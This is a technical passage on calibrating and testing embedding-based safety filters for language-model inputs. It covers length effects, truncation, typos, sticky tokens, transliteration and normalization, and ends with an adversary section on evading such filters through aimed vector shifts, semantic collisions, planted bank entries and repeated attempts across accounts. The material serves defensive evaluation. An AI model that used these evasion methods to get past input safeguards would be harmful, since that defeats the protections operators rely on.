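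Window scoring greatly improved the hidden-state branch, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 achieved the best results in the table without it, once the bank contained longer examples. These examples helped even though the encoder truncates all text to 256 tokens. The original bank may have contained many prompts far below that limit, or long prompts may be written differently from short ones. In either case, a developer should try adding long examples to the bank before switching to a larger encoder.

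### When truncation matters

The truncating encoder detected harm well because the harmful topic usually ran through the whole prompt. Ronchetti scored the first, middle and final 256 tokens of the long prompts separately. The AUROCs for these segments were 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808 on the prompts selected for Qwen, and 0.853, 0.875 and 0.847 on those selected for Gemma, so the opening was about as informative as the rest. The encoder would miss a single harmful sentence near the end of a long, otherwise harmless email, because it would never process that sentence.

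In the hallucination test, each input consisted of a source passage, a question and an answer, in that order. The 256-token limit cut off the question and answer in 61% to 66% of medium inputs and in all long ones. In those cases, the encoder did not receive the answer being judged. Its AUROC on long inputs was 0.460 to 0.499.

Truncation wasn't the only problem, because the encoder scored just 0.513 to 0.523 even on short, untruncated inputs. An encoder with a limit of 32,768 tokens also stayed near chance, even when Ronchetti split the passage into chunks and attached the question and answer to each. Removing truncation can't help when similarity to stored examples misses the details that decide whether an answer follows from a passage.

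On this task, window scoring reduced the AUROC of the hidden-state branch on long inputs from 0.607 to 0.562, because all but the last few states came before the answer. Windows help only if each one contains everything needed for the decision.

### How length changes the background

Crowding changes the scores of unrelated texts, so it affects the threshold. Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, and computed the average cosine between comments at each length. The commenters and topics were the same at every length.

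| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE-base | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.125 to 0.151 at all lengths | 0.125 to 0.151 at all lengths |

With BGE, a threshold of 0.60 is well above the background similarity for ten-word comments and below it for 150-word ones. A deny-list with this threshold could work well on short comments but flag a large share of harmless long ones, while an allow-list would admit long off-topic texts. These averages come from pairs of texts of equal length, but a filter often compares a long input with short anchors, so a developer should measure similarity for the combinations of lengths that the filter handles.

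The direction of the length effect also varies. On answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, similarity barely changed with length under BGE, but under mpnet it fell with length up to about 40 words. Using a sentence encoder therefore doesn't rule out a length effect, even if the encoder did well on someone else's texts.

Liu and Shu discovered the problem while rechecking one of Liu's earlier results. That study had found that comments by conservative Reddit users became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while those by liberal users changed much less. But the conservative users' comments had also shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stayed stable in length. To find out how much of the result length explained, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and month. This length-only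 placebo, which preserved nothing but the comments' lengths, reproduced 81% of the reported difference between the groups.

An operator can use the same idea when the share of requests that a filter flags changes. Suppose it rises from 2.0% one month to 2.6% the next. The operator draws a sample of the first month's requests that has the second month's mix of lengths. If the filter flags 2.5% of that sample, most of the rise comes from longer requests, not new subjects. The check needs no labels or new embeddings.

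### Length as a hidden clue

Length can also make a filter's test results look too good. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies linear classifiers that detect prompt injections from an AI agent's hidden states. In the usual test, the attacked and harmless examples come from different points in a conversation and follow different amounts of text. A simple classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

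When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same conversation minus the injected text, the AUROC of this simple classifier dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75. It stayed above 0.5 because the injection adds length. The real detectors, trained in the usual way, wrongly flagged a median of 80% of these clean conversations, even in applications included in their training data. Adding clean conversations and harmless look-alikes to the training data and changing the classifier reduced this to 17%. Most of the reduction came from the new data, since the new classifier still flagged 59% when trained on the old data.

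A nearest-neighbour filter has no training step, but its bank can contain the same length bias. If the rejected anchors are mostly long and the allowed ones mostly short, a long harmless input may attract rejected neighbours because of its length. The rejected and allowed anchors should therefore have similar lengths. Before trusting a test set, a developer can compute the AUROC of the token count alone. If it is far from 0.5, a classifier can beat chance on the test by detecting length, and the developer should add harmless texts that match the harmful ones in length.

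### The risk of centring and rescaling

Liu and Shu found that centring DeBERTa's vectors, then scaling them back to length 1, did not stop the average cosine from varying with text length. Centring seems an obvious remedy for crowding because long texts move towards a shared direction. But very short and very long comments each lay in their own region away from the overall average, so centring turned a steady rise into a U-shape, with average cosines of 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

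Centring and rescaling can also reverse the order of similarities, as in this example with a sample average of (0.9, 0).

| Pair of texts | Vectors | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) | 0.98 | −0.05 |
| Unusual | (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The two typical texts are close to the average, so subtracting the average leaves only the short vectors (0.095, 0.1) and (0.095, −0.1). Scaling these vectors to length 1 magnifies the tiny difference between them, which makes the two texts seem unrelated.

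Liu and Shu found this reversal in real data. In an earlier experiment, short stories by writers who had received one idea from an AI model were more alike than stories by writers without help. Uncorrected embeddings from all three encoders showed the same pattern, but centring and rescaling reversed it in all three. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so centring left them with shorter vectors, which rescaling then magnified.

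kNNGuard also subtracts an average and scales to length 1, so an input near the centre of its bank could get neighbours that depend mostly on noise. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts within length bands instead of relying on centring. If a developer does centre the vectors, straight-line distance to a class average is a safer score than cosine, provided nothing rescales the vectors afterwards, because subtracting the same vector from everything leaves such distances unchanged.

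### The dispute over the cause

Researchers disagree about why the embeddings of long texts crowd together. In *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) attribute the crowding to length itself. The encoder's attention mechanism mixes each token's vector with those of other tokens, which smooths out the differences between them. They argue that this smoothing is stronger for longer inputs, so long texts end up with similar embeddings.

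Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller distances between longer texts to pooling combined with changes of topic within a text. They lengthened sentences by repeating the same sentence, which leaves the topic unchanged, by adding the sentences that came next in the source text, or by adding random sentences from the same collection. On scientific abstracts encoded with BGE-large, going from one sentence to ten random ones reduced the average distance between texts about three times as much as repeating one sentence ten times. Adding the next sentences from the source had an intermediate effect. The ranking was the same with two other encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2.

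They also tested whether a search with the original sentence still found its lengthened version. When the sentence was repeated, the right text came first in 98% to 100% of searches. For BGE-large on the abstracts, it came first in about 42% of searches with ten consecutive sentences and about 57% with ten random ones. This test probably exaggerates the harm from topic changes, because in both kinds of mixture about ten texts contain the original sentence but only one counts as correct. With repetition, only one text contains it.

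The evidence on distances is stronger and helps explain an oddity in Liu and Shu's results. Under mpnet, longer excerpts of the same comments were no more similar to each other than short ones, but mixing random sentences did make texts more similar. For that encoder, topic changes seem to matter more than length. A supporter of the length account could reply that repeating a sentence is an unnatural way to lengthen a text, and repetition did make texts somewhat more similar. Under BGE and DeBERTa, similarity also rose clearly with length on ordinary comments of no more than 150 words.

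An encoder's training probably matters too. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) reports that encoders with contrastive training tend to lose less information in mean pooling than the language models they came from. Contrastive training can't be the whole explanation, since BGE had it and its embeddings still crowded together.

Both accounts give a reason to split long texts, but where to split depends on which one is right. Windows of equal size are enough if length is the cause. If topic changes are the cause, the splits should come where the subject changes, and a long text on one subject can stay whole. Gao and colleagues built a splitter that divides texts by subject and report better retrieval than with standard splitters, but they didn't test it on harmful content. Fixed windows are also easier to calibrate.

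### Short inputs

Very short texts have the opposite problem from dilution, because one ambiguous word can determine the score. In a mean-pooled text of five tokens, each token supplies a fifth of the average. Such short texts are common. About a fifth of the Reddit comments in Liu and Shu's sample had 15 words or fewer.

A threshold set on longer texts may also be wrong for short ones, even if the encoder handles long texts well. Under mpnet, the shorter Stack Exchange excerpts had higher cosine similarity to one another than those of about 40 words did, so a deny-list could raise more false alarms on them. A bank with only paragraph-length examples is mismatched with short inputs, just as a bank of short examples is with long inputs.

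Many short chat messages also mean little by themselves. "Yes, do the second one" may approve a recipe or an attack. A filter for conversations should encode such a message together with the preceding turns, and the examples in its bank should have the same format.

### Testing by length

An overall error rate can hide a failure on long texts if most of the test set is short. A developer can check for this as follows:

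1. Count tokens with the encoder's own tokenizer and divide the test inputs into length bands, with one boundary at the truncation limit.
2. Report recall and the false-positive rate for each band at the deployed threshold.
3. Insert known harmful texts into harmless ones of increasing length, at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, and measure recall again.
4. Add anchors from every band that occurs in traffic, with similar lengths for both labels.
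5. Score long inputs by windows, and set a threshold for each band.

The insertion test in step 3 follows the design of Chen and colleagues. It separates two causes of missed harm. If recall drops suddenly once the harmful text lies beyond a certain position, the cause is truncation. If recall falls gradually with total length at every position, the more likely cause is dilution.

The examples in each bank should cover the same range of lengths as the inputs sent to it. Ronchetti sent every input above 256 tokens to a bank whose examples all had more than 512, so inputs between those lengths were compared only with longer examples. On medium-length hallucination inputs, the separate banks reached an AUROC of 0.649 with hidden states, while the mixed bank reached 0.853. Ronchetti attributes the difference to this length mismatch.

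Each band needs enough harmless inputs for its own threshold. At 1,000 per threshold, as recommended earlier, five bands would need about 5,000 confirmed harmless inputs. If long inputs are rare, it's better to use fewer bands than to set a threshold from a few dozen texts.

### Scoring by windows and its price

Window scoring splits a text into windows, encodes each one with the sentence encoder and combines their scores. A harmful passage that fills a window has a cosine of 1 with a matching anchor, compared with 0.32 in the ten-passage document. Ronchetti used windows of about 256 tokens with an overlap of 64, so any statement of up to 64 tokens lies completely inside one window. The final window should start early enough to be full size, because a leftover piece of ten tokens would have the same problems as a short text.

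The simplest rule flags a document if its highest-scoring window exceeds the threshold. But every window is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless window has a false-positive rate f and errors are independent, a document with w windows has a false-positive rate of

1 − (1 − f)^w

A text of about 7,700 tokens has 40 windows. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless windows, it would wrongly flag about 18% of harmless documents of this length (1 − 0.995^40).

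| Windows per document | Documents wrongly flagged at 0.5% per window | Rate per window that keeps documents at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.10% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 0.0125% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 0.005% |

Errors within a document are rarely independent, because its windows usually share a subject and a style. If all 40 windows always gave the same result, the false-positive rate for documents would be only 0.5%. Whatever the dependence, the rate can't exceed 40 × 0.5%, or 20%. A developer can account for both the number of windows and their dependence by calibrating on whole documents. The program records the highest window score of each harmless document in a length band and sets the threshold from the ranking of those scores. Longer documents then get a higher threshold, which lowers recall.

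Averaging the two highest window scores makes the filter less sensitive to a single outlier. A text whose top two scores are 0.9 and 0.2 averages 0.55, while one with two scores of 0.7 averages 0.7. But a harmful passage confined to one window looks like an outlier too, so averaging suits texts in which the harmful topic runs throughout, as in Ronchetti's test. The maximum score works better for finding a harmful sentence hidden in a long document.

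Google DeepMind faced a similar trade-off with small classifiers that detect requests for cyberattacks from the internal states of its Gemini model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. Averaging over all tokens diluted the signal, and an average with learned weights raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Taking the highest token score, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, worked better. Training on long prompts gave similar results but increased the training cost more than tenfold.

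Scoring windows separately can miss harm spread across a text, such as a set of instructions whose individual steps look innocent. A filter can score the whole text as well as its windows and flag the input if either score is too high. Calibration on harmless documents must then include both scores, because the extra check adds false alarms.

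## Finding distortions caused by tokenization

Two texts with the same length and meaning can get different scores because of how the tokenizer splits them. A one-letter typo can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones, so the encoder starts from different vectors.

### How a misspelling changes the tokens

Most tokenizers use a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 to 260,000 tokens. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build this vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. A typical vocabulary might contain "breakfast" but not "brekfast", which the tokenizer could split into "br", "ek" and "fast".

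The starting vector for "breakfast" comes from many sentences about morning meals. "Fast" also has a well-trained vector, but for the wrong meaning, and "ek" appears inside many unrelated words. Training adjusts a token's starting vector mainly when the token occurs in the training text, so a very rare token's vector may stay close to its random initial values. The encoder's layers can often recover the intended word from context, but a short prompt provides little context.

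Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that replacing a single character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors than those that use smaller pieces.

### Typing errors and capitals

*Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports how small changes to sentences such as "I like this color" affect their embeddings. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original and altered sentences when embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

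| Change | Average number of character edits | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1.09 | 0.983 |
| Spelling variant ("colour") | 1.20 | 0.956 |
| Contraction ("can't") | 2.54 | 0.895 |
| Synonym | 5.89 | 0.828 |
| Typing error | 1.03 | 0.775 |

A typing error changes about as many characters as a spelling variant but lowers the cosine much more, probably because both accepted spellings are common in training text. If an input matched an anchor except for one typing error, its score would fall from 1 to about 0.78 on average, below the 0.80 threshold used in some shipped filters. A single error would normally lower the score less in a longer text.

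Tao and colleagues tested heavier damage on nine sentence encoders. The encoders kept only 51% to 63% of their correlation with human similarity ratings after random replacement of 10% of the characters, and 87% to 89% after deletion of 10% of the words. The character test is harsher because replacing one character in ten alters about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9^5), so it is a stress test rather than a model of ordinary typing.

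Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, studied more natural changes. They used encoders to match social-media claims with published fact-checks, then edited the claims. The table shows the change in mean average precision, which is 100 when the right fact-check is always ranked first.

| Encoder | Heavy typing errors | All capitals | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
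| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | −13.6 | 0.0 | −5.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | −8.4 | 0.0 | −8.5 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | −13.9 | −35.4 | −6.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The first two encoders ignore capitalization, while all-distilroberta-v1 has different tokens for "apple" and "Apple". NV-Embed-v2 is built from a language model with 7 billion parameters and is much slower. Heavy typing errors also lowered its score by 3.0 points on a second dataset.

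*SAGE*, a benchmark by Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), applies a stricter test, in which a document must be more similar to a copy with superficial changes than to its own summary, and more similar to the summary than to a copy with a changed meaning. Five commercial encoders met this condition for only 1.1% to 31.9% of documents, while a simple count of character edits met it for 33.3%. The test also includes synonyms and negations, and a document that fails any part counts as a failure, so the low scores don't show that spelling changes alone distort the encoders' similarity scores.

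### Typing errors in hidden states

Filters that read a language model's hidden state at the last token are vulnerable to ordinary typing changes. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a linear classifier that detects malicious prompts from this state. After about three such changes per message, some close to the end, AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Choosing a new threshold could not restore the original performance.

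A typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect faded to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a short fixed text after the message and read the hidden state a few tokens later. This reduced the recall loss from 12.0 to 0.6 percentage points. kNNGuard also reads the hidden state at the last token, so this fix is worth testing there, with the same text added after every anchor.

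### Sticky tokens

Some tokens distort an encoder's scores even when the text contains no errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, call a token sticky if repeatedly inserting it into one of two sentences brings their similarity close to a fixed value, whatever the sentences say. That value, u, is the average cosine between the tokens in the encoder's vocabulary when each is encoded as a separate text. Formally, a token t is sticky if

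|cos(s₁, s₂ with n copies of t) − u| ≤ ε

for all sentence pairs, whether the copies go at the beginning, at the end or in random places. Chen and colleagues used eight copies and set the tolerance ε separately for each encoder.

Testing every token on every pair would take too long, so the detector first selects sentence pairs with a similarity below u and removes tokens that ordinary text can't produce. It then tries each remaining token on five pairs, shortlists the 2% with the strongest pull, and checks those on all the selected pairs. It found 868 sticky tokens across 40 encoders. About 7% were control markers, which programs use for tasks such as separating segments, and about 22% contained characters from outside the English alphabet.

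The number of sticky tokens wasn't consistently related to the size of the model or its vocabulary. Two encoders with about 7 billion parameters had 2 and 103 sticky tokens. Chen and colleagues suspect that anisotropy is the cause, with sticky tokens pulling texts towards a direction that all embeddings share, but they haven't tested this rigorously.

In the worst case, inserting sticky tokens reduced the retrieval score of sentence-t5-base on a medical collection from 28.6 to 13.7, a loss of 52%. Ordinary tokens reduced it only to 28.5. But UAE-Large-V1 lost just 1.7% on a collection of scientific claims and nothing on the medical one. Across five encoders and six tasks, sticky tokens lowered scores more than ordinary ones in 23 of 30 comparisons, by an average of 2.2 points.

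### Why the pull can raise or lower a score

A simplified model shows why the pull works in both directions. Suppose inserting the token adds w times a fixed unit vector to the text's embedding, and both the text and the anchor have a cosine of u with that vector. If the original score was s, the new one is

(s + wu) / √(1 + w² + 2wu)

As w grows, this approaches u for any s. With u = 0.74, the average for e5-base, an original score of 0.30 rises to 0.68 at w = 4 and 0.73 at w = 20. A score of 0.90 falls to 0.81 at w = 4 and 0.76 at w = 20.

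The consequences depend on which side of u the filter's threshold lies.

| Filter | Threshold above u | Threshold below u |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-list | Misses harmful inputs | Blocks harmless inputs |
| Allow-list | Refuses permitted inputs | Admits unwanted inputs |

Among the encoders Chen and colleagues tested, u ranged from 0.19 for all-mpnet-base-v2 to 0.88 for a version of SimCSE. With all-mpnet-base-v2, almost any useful threshold is above u, so the main risk is that a deny-list will miss harmful text. With e5-base, a threshold of 0.70 is below u, so the main risk is false alarms. These averages come from single tokens, and the scores of a filter that takes the highest of many cosines will settle at a higher value. A developer should therefore measure where the filter's scores settle using its own anchors.

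Ordinary users rarely repeat a token eight times, so accidental damage should be uncommon. Chen and colleagues offer no remedy, but an operator can run their detector on the chosen encoder, remove control markers from incoming text and flag long runs of one repeated token. Someone may also look for harmful tokens on purpose, which is a problem for adversarial testing to address.

### Scripts and languages

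Many people type languages such as Russian or Chinese in Latin letters because it is easier on their keyboard. *Lost in Transliteration* (Chari, Ounis and MacAvaney, 2025) tested how this affects search with BGE-M3, a widely used multilingual encoder. The scores in the table are mean reciprocal ranks. Each query scores one divided by the position of its first correct result, or zero if there is none in the top ten, and these scores are then averaged.

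| Queries | Original encoder | After training on both scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 0.234 | 0.264 |
| Chinese in Latin letters | 0.008 | 0.138 |
| Russian in Cyrillic | 0.244 | 0.277 |
| Russian in Latin letters | 0.124 | 0.263 |

A deny-list with Cyrillic anchors could similarly miss a harmful request typed in Latin letters. Training on both scripts almost closed the gap for Russian but closed only about half of it for Chinese. It also worsened results for queries in the normal script on a separate collection of news articles.

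*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that language models process romanized text and text in the original script in separate parts of their internal space, even when they translate both about equally well.

*IndicTriMix* (2026) reports an average similarity above 0.85 between generated mixed-language sentences and their single-language versions. It's hard to tell whether that is high without knowing how the same encoders score unrelated sentences. *Code Mixologist* (2026) notes that standard multilingual models don't guarantee similar vectors for a mixed-language sentence and its single-language version, and recommends contrastive training on such pairs.

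Languages with little training data have another disadvantage because tokenizers often split their words into many pieces. At five tokens per word, an encoder with a 256-token limit processes only about 50 words. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's hidden states for English prompts and tested them in nine other languages.

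| Language | AUROC, unrelated harmless prompts | AUROC, harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the detector is barely better than guessing when tested with look-alikes from XSTest, although it seems to work in every language when tested with unrelated harmless prompts. The number of tokens per word accounted for roughly half of the difference between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, but nine languages are too few to establish a cause. Hindi had slightly more tokens per word than Amharic and a much smaller loss. These results come from a trained classifier, so a cosine filter such as the export-control gate needs its own test, with look-alikes in each language it serves.

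### Normalizing text before encoding

Normalization converts different ways of writing the same text into a single form before the encoder processes it. Each normalization step can also damage legitimate text.

| Step | What it repairs | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to the Unicode form NFKC, which replaces variants of characters with standard ones | Full-width letters and ligatures | Exponents: "10⁵" becomes "105" |
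| Remove invisible characters | Words with hidden breaks | Persian and some Indian scripts, which need certain invisible characters |
| Replace look-alike letters | Latin words that contain a few Cyrillic letters | Genuine Russian or Greek words |
| Convert to lower case | Irregular capitals | The difference between "Polish" and "polish" |
| Remove accents | Inconsistent use of accents | French "pêche" (peach) and "péché" (sin), which both become "peche" |
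| Correct spelling | Typing errors | Names, slang, drug names and program code |

NFKC doesn't replace Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters or remove every invisible character, so each task needs its own step. Replacing look-alikes only within words that mix alphabets is safer. An operator can skip lower-casing if the encoder's tokenizer already does it.

Tao and colleagues expect character-level cleaning, such as spell-checking, to help most with encoders. Magomere and colleagues used a more powerful method, having GPT-4o rewrite each claim in a standard form. With all-mpnet-base-v2, this raised the score on claims with typing errors from 0.68 to 0.78, and on Nigerian Pidgin from 0.65 to 0.73. Training the encoder to give altered and original claims similar vectors raised the typing-error score only to 0.73, but this method needs no extra model at run time. Rewriting with a large model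 removes much of a cosine filter's speed advantage and may change what the user asked.

The operator should normalize anchors and inputs the same way. A deny-list can limit the damage by scoring both the original and normalized text and using the higher score, provided it is calibrated the same way. Scoring both is also useful because the language model behind the filter may receive the original text.

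Normalization can't supply knowledge that the encoder lacks. In *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026), a larger encoder improved results for Arabic and Chinese but worsened them for Basque and Luxembourgish, which were probably almost absent from the training data. Automatic conversion to another script isn't a full solution either. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) reports that conversion produced spellings such as "naremdra modi", which is close but not identical to the established spelling. According to *Scripts Through Time* (2026), adding converted text often raises similarity as much for random sentence pairs as for correct ones.

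### Flagging abnormal token counts

Text that the tokenizer breaks into unusually small pieces deserves a second check. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) measure this in *Broken-Token* by dividing the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. One 613-character English passage had 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After they disguised it with a simple cipher, it had 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

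They tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and 100,000 encoded versions. With thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokenizer, the check classified 99.7% to 99.9% of texts correctly. They seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same texts, so the accuracy may be slightly too high. The check finds disguised text but not a few typing errors in a long prompt, because these hardly change the ratio. If only part of a text is disguised, the operator can apply the check to short windows of the text.

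The method works much less well for Chinese and Arabic, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer to recognize such scripts. Other legitimate text can also look abnormal, including program code, chemical names and languages that the tokenizer handles badly. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that Nepali needed many tokens regardless of how much Nepali text was used to build the tokenizer. Text with an abnormal ratio should therefore go to another check instead of being blocked, and each language needs its own limit.

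### Measuring how far scores move

A developer can measure the remaining sensitivity with changes that preserve the meaning:

1. Select labelled harmful and harmless inputs, including many that score close to the threshold.
2. Apply one change at a time, such as a typing error, different capitals, extra spaces or another script.
3. Have someone confirm that each altered text still means the same.
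4. Record how far the score moves, and divide that by the original distance from the threshold.

Suppose a deny-list has a threshold of 0.70 and a typing error lowers two harmful requests' scores by 0.06. A request that scored 0.85 falls to 0.79 and is still blocked, but one that scored 0.74 falls to 0.68 and passes. If 95% of such errors move a score by less than 0.06, inputs within 0.06 of the threshold need a second check.

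*perturber* (Tran, 2026) provides a free tool with 68 kinds of text changes, including look-alike and invisible characters, but doesn't measure their effect on encoders. A language model classified every pair with changed formatting as having the same meaning, but only 74% of pairs with word-level changes such as typing errors and synonyms. Step 3 is therefore necessary even with a ready-made tool.

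The report should count changed decisions in both directions, because they can cancel out. In Tran's preview of tests on language models, swapping easily confused words hardly affected overall accuracy, yet about fifty answers changed for each model. A filter's recall could stay the same while different harmful requests get through. The number of inputs also matters, because even if no decision changes across 300 independent inputs, the true rate of changes could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

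## What an adversary can exploit, and what limits it

Typing errors, long inputs and unusual wording make a filter fail by accident. An adversary looks for failures deliberately and needs only one. The difficulty of the search depends on how much the adversary knows about the filter and learns from each attempt.

### Three kinds of access

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes attackers who know everything about a system from those who can only submit inputs and see the results, with many cases in between. For a cosine filter, the main questions are whether an attacker has the encoder, the scores and the reference bank.

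| Access | Weakness it opens |
|---|---|
| Public encoder | Outsiders can compute the same vectors and learn which texts lie close together without sending the filter anything |
| Secret encoder | Outsiders depend on the filter's decisions or on another encoder, whose vectors may be arranged differently |
| Visible scores | Each attempt shows how far the input is from the threshold and whether a change moved it closer |
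| Hidden scores | Each attempt shows only which side of the threshold the input is on |
| Closed bank | Outsiders have to guess where the anchors lie |
| Bank open to outsiders | They can add anchors that distort other people's results, such as planted hubs |

A developer should assume that the adversary knows the encoder, because many filters use encoders that anyone can download, and a secret encoder may not stay secret. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied two image matchers whose developers had not published the details. Apple's was present on every Apple device, and code for Microsoft's had leaked.

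A secret bank gives some protection even then, because outsiders don't know which anchors to aim at or avoid. But someone who knows the method and has an item that is in the bank can compute the item's entry, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out about Apple's matcher. A topic gate's anchors are even easier to guess, because the service has to tell its users what it covers. Secrecy offers no protection when the filter runs on the user's computer, as Stable Diffusion's safety checker can, because the user controls the whole program.

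### A turn of five degrees

Suppose an input has a cosine of 0.85 with a harmful anchor and the threshold is 0.80. The corresponding angles are 31.8 and 36.9 degrees, so the input passes if its vector turns about 5 degrees directly away from the anchor. In general, the smallest turn that takes a score s down to a threshold θ is

arccos θ − arccos s

A turn of this size moves the tip of a unit vector by only 0.09. An allow-list has equally small margins. An input whose cosine with one anchor is 0.75 needs to turn 4.5 degrees towards that anchor to reach 0.80.

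A 5-degree turn in a random direction would lower the score only from 0.85 to 0.847. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the anchor, so a turn by an angle φ multiplies the cosine by about cos φ. A random turn would have to be about 20 degrees to bring the score down to 0.80. Harmless variation can therefore leave a filter's decisions unchanged even though a much smaller, well-aimed change would reverse them.

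However, an adversary can't turn the vector freely. The new text must have the required vector and still serve its purpose, and to pass a deny-list, it must keep its similarity to every anchor below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would widen the margin in the example to 13.8 degrees, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### Different texts with nearly the same vector

An encoder can't give every text a clearly different vector because there are too many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10^1146 possible sequences of 256 tokens. About 10^410 patches with a radius of 5 degrees can cover every direction in 384 dimensions, so the average patch contains the vectors of more than 10^700 sequences. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, but the filter encodes them too.

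If the vectors for two texts are 5 degrees apart, their angles to any anchor differ by at most 5 degrees. Choosing different anchors or keeping the anchors secret can't increase that limit.

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) showed that people can deliberately create semantic collisions, which are unrelated texts that a model judges to be similar. The attacks worked on models that detect paraphrases, rank documents, suggest replies or select sentences for summaries. The paraphrase models read both texts together instead of comparing two separate vectors, so the problem isn't limited to cosine similarity. In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found that unreadable text can replace a meaningful query in retrieval.

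A high cosine is evidence of shared meaning only when nobody has chosen the text to score high. A better formula for comparing the vectors can't fully solve this, because no method can recover information from the vectors once the encoder has discarded it (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Similarity Is Not Validity*).

### Accidental and worst-case error

Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests. An adversary who submits 100 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. Similar wordings would tend to fail together, which lowers this figure, but an adversary who learns from each attempt could raise it.

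Apple's photo matcher shows that a convincing estimate of accidental error can be irrelevant to deliberate attacks. Apple (2021) planned to compare photos uploaded to its servers with known images of child sexual abuse, using perceptual hashes, which are short codes designed to be the same for similar images. In a test with 100 million other photos, the matcher produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and planned to require about 30 matches before anyone could review an account. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photos would contain 0.1 false matches on average, so 30 independent errors would be practically impossible.

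That calculation doesn't cover images that someone has altered to match, because anyone who can make one such image can make 30. Apple's design therefore included a second, independent hash and human review. It also accepted an entry into the bank only if child safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied it independently, which would make a planted entry harder to add. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism of its privacy and security.

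Accidental errors can also be much more common for one kind of input than they are overall. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several pairs of different faces with the same Apple hash after processing about 65,000 unaltered photos. With an ideal hash of that length, they would have needed about 280 trillion photos. They compared every photo with every other, about two billion pairs, so the result doesn't directly contradict Apple's count, but it shows that a test on varied photos can miss a weakness that affects faces.

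### Hidden scores, rate limits and monitoring

Hiding the scores takes almost no effort and removes the attacker's most useful feedback. However, NIST notes that attackers who see only a model's labels can still find inputs that it misclassifies. Rate limits reduce how many inputs an attacker can try from one account. In the example with a 1% chance per attempt, a limit of ten attempts instead of 100 reduces the probability of success from 63% to 10%, but an attacker with ten accounts can bring it back to 63%.

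An operator can also look for groups of similar requests, which often indicate that someone is probing the filter. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) warns that this can flag harmless series, such as stills from a security camera. According to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), the task is harder for text because users can reword requests freely, many harmless requests are alike, and one person may use many accounts. A group of similar requests is therefore a better reason to investigate than to block.

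### Extra checks and how well they work

The most useful comparison of extra checks comes from semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. An adversary can try to store a bad answer under a question that resembles other people's questions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested several defences on about 2,400 such entries, with each defence set to reject about 5% of valid matches. The table shows the share of bad entries each defence blocked.

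| Defence | Fluent entries, harder set | Fluent entries, easier set | Entries with machine-optimized text | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cosine threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | None |
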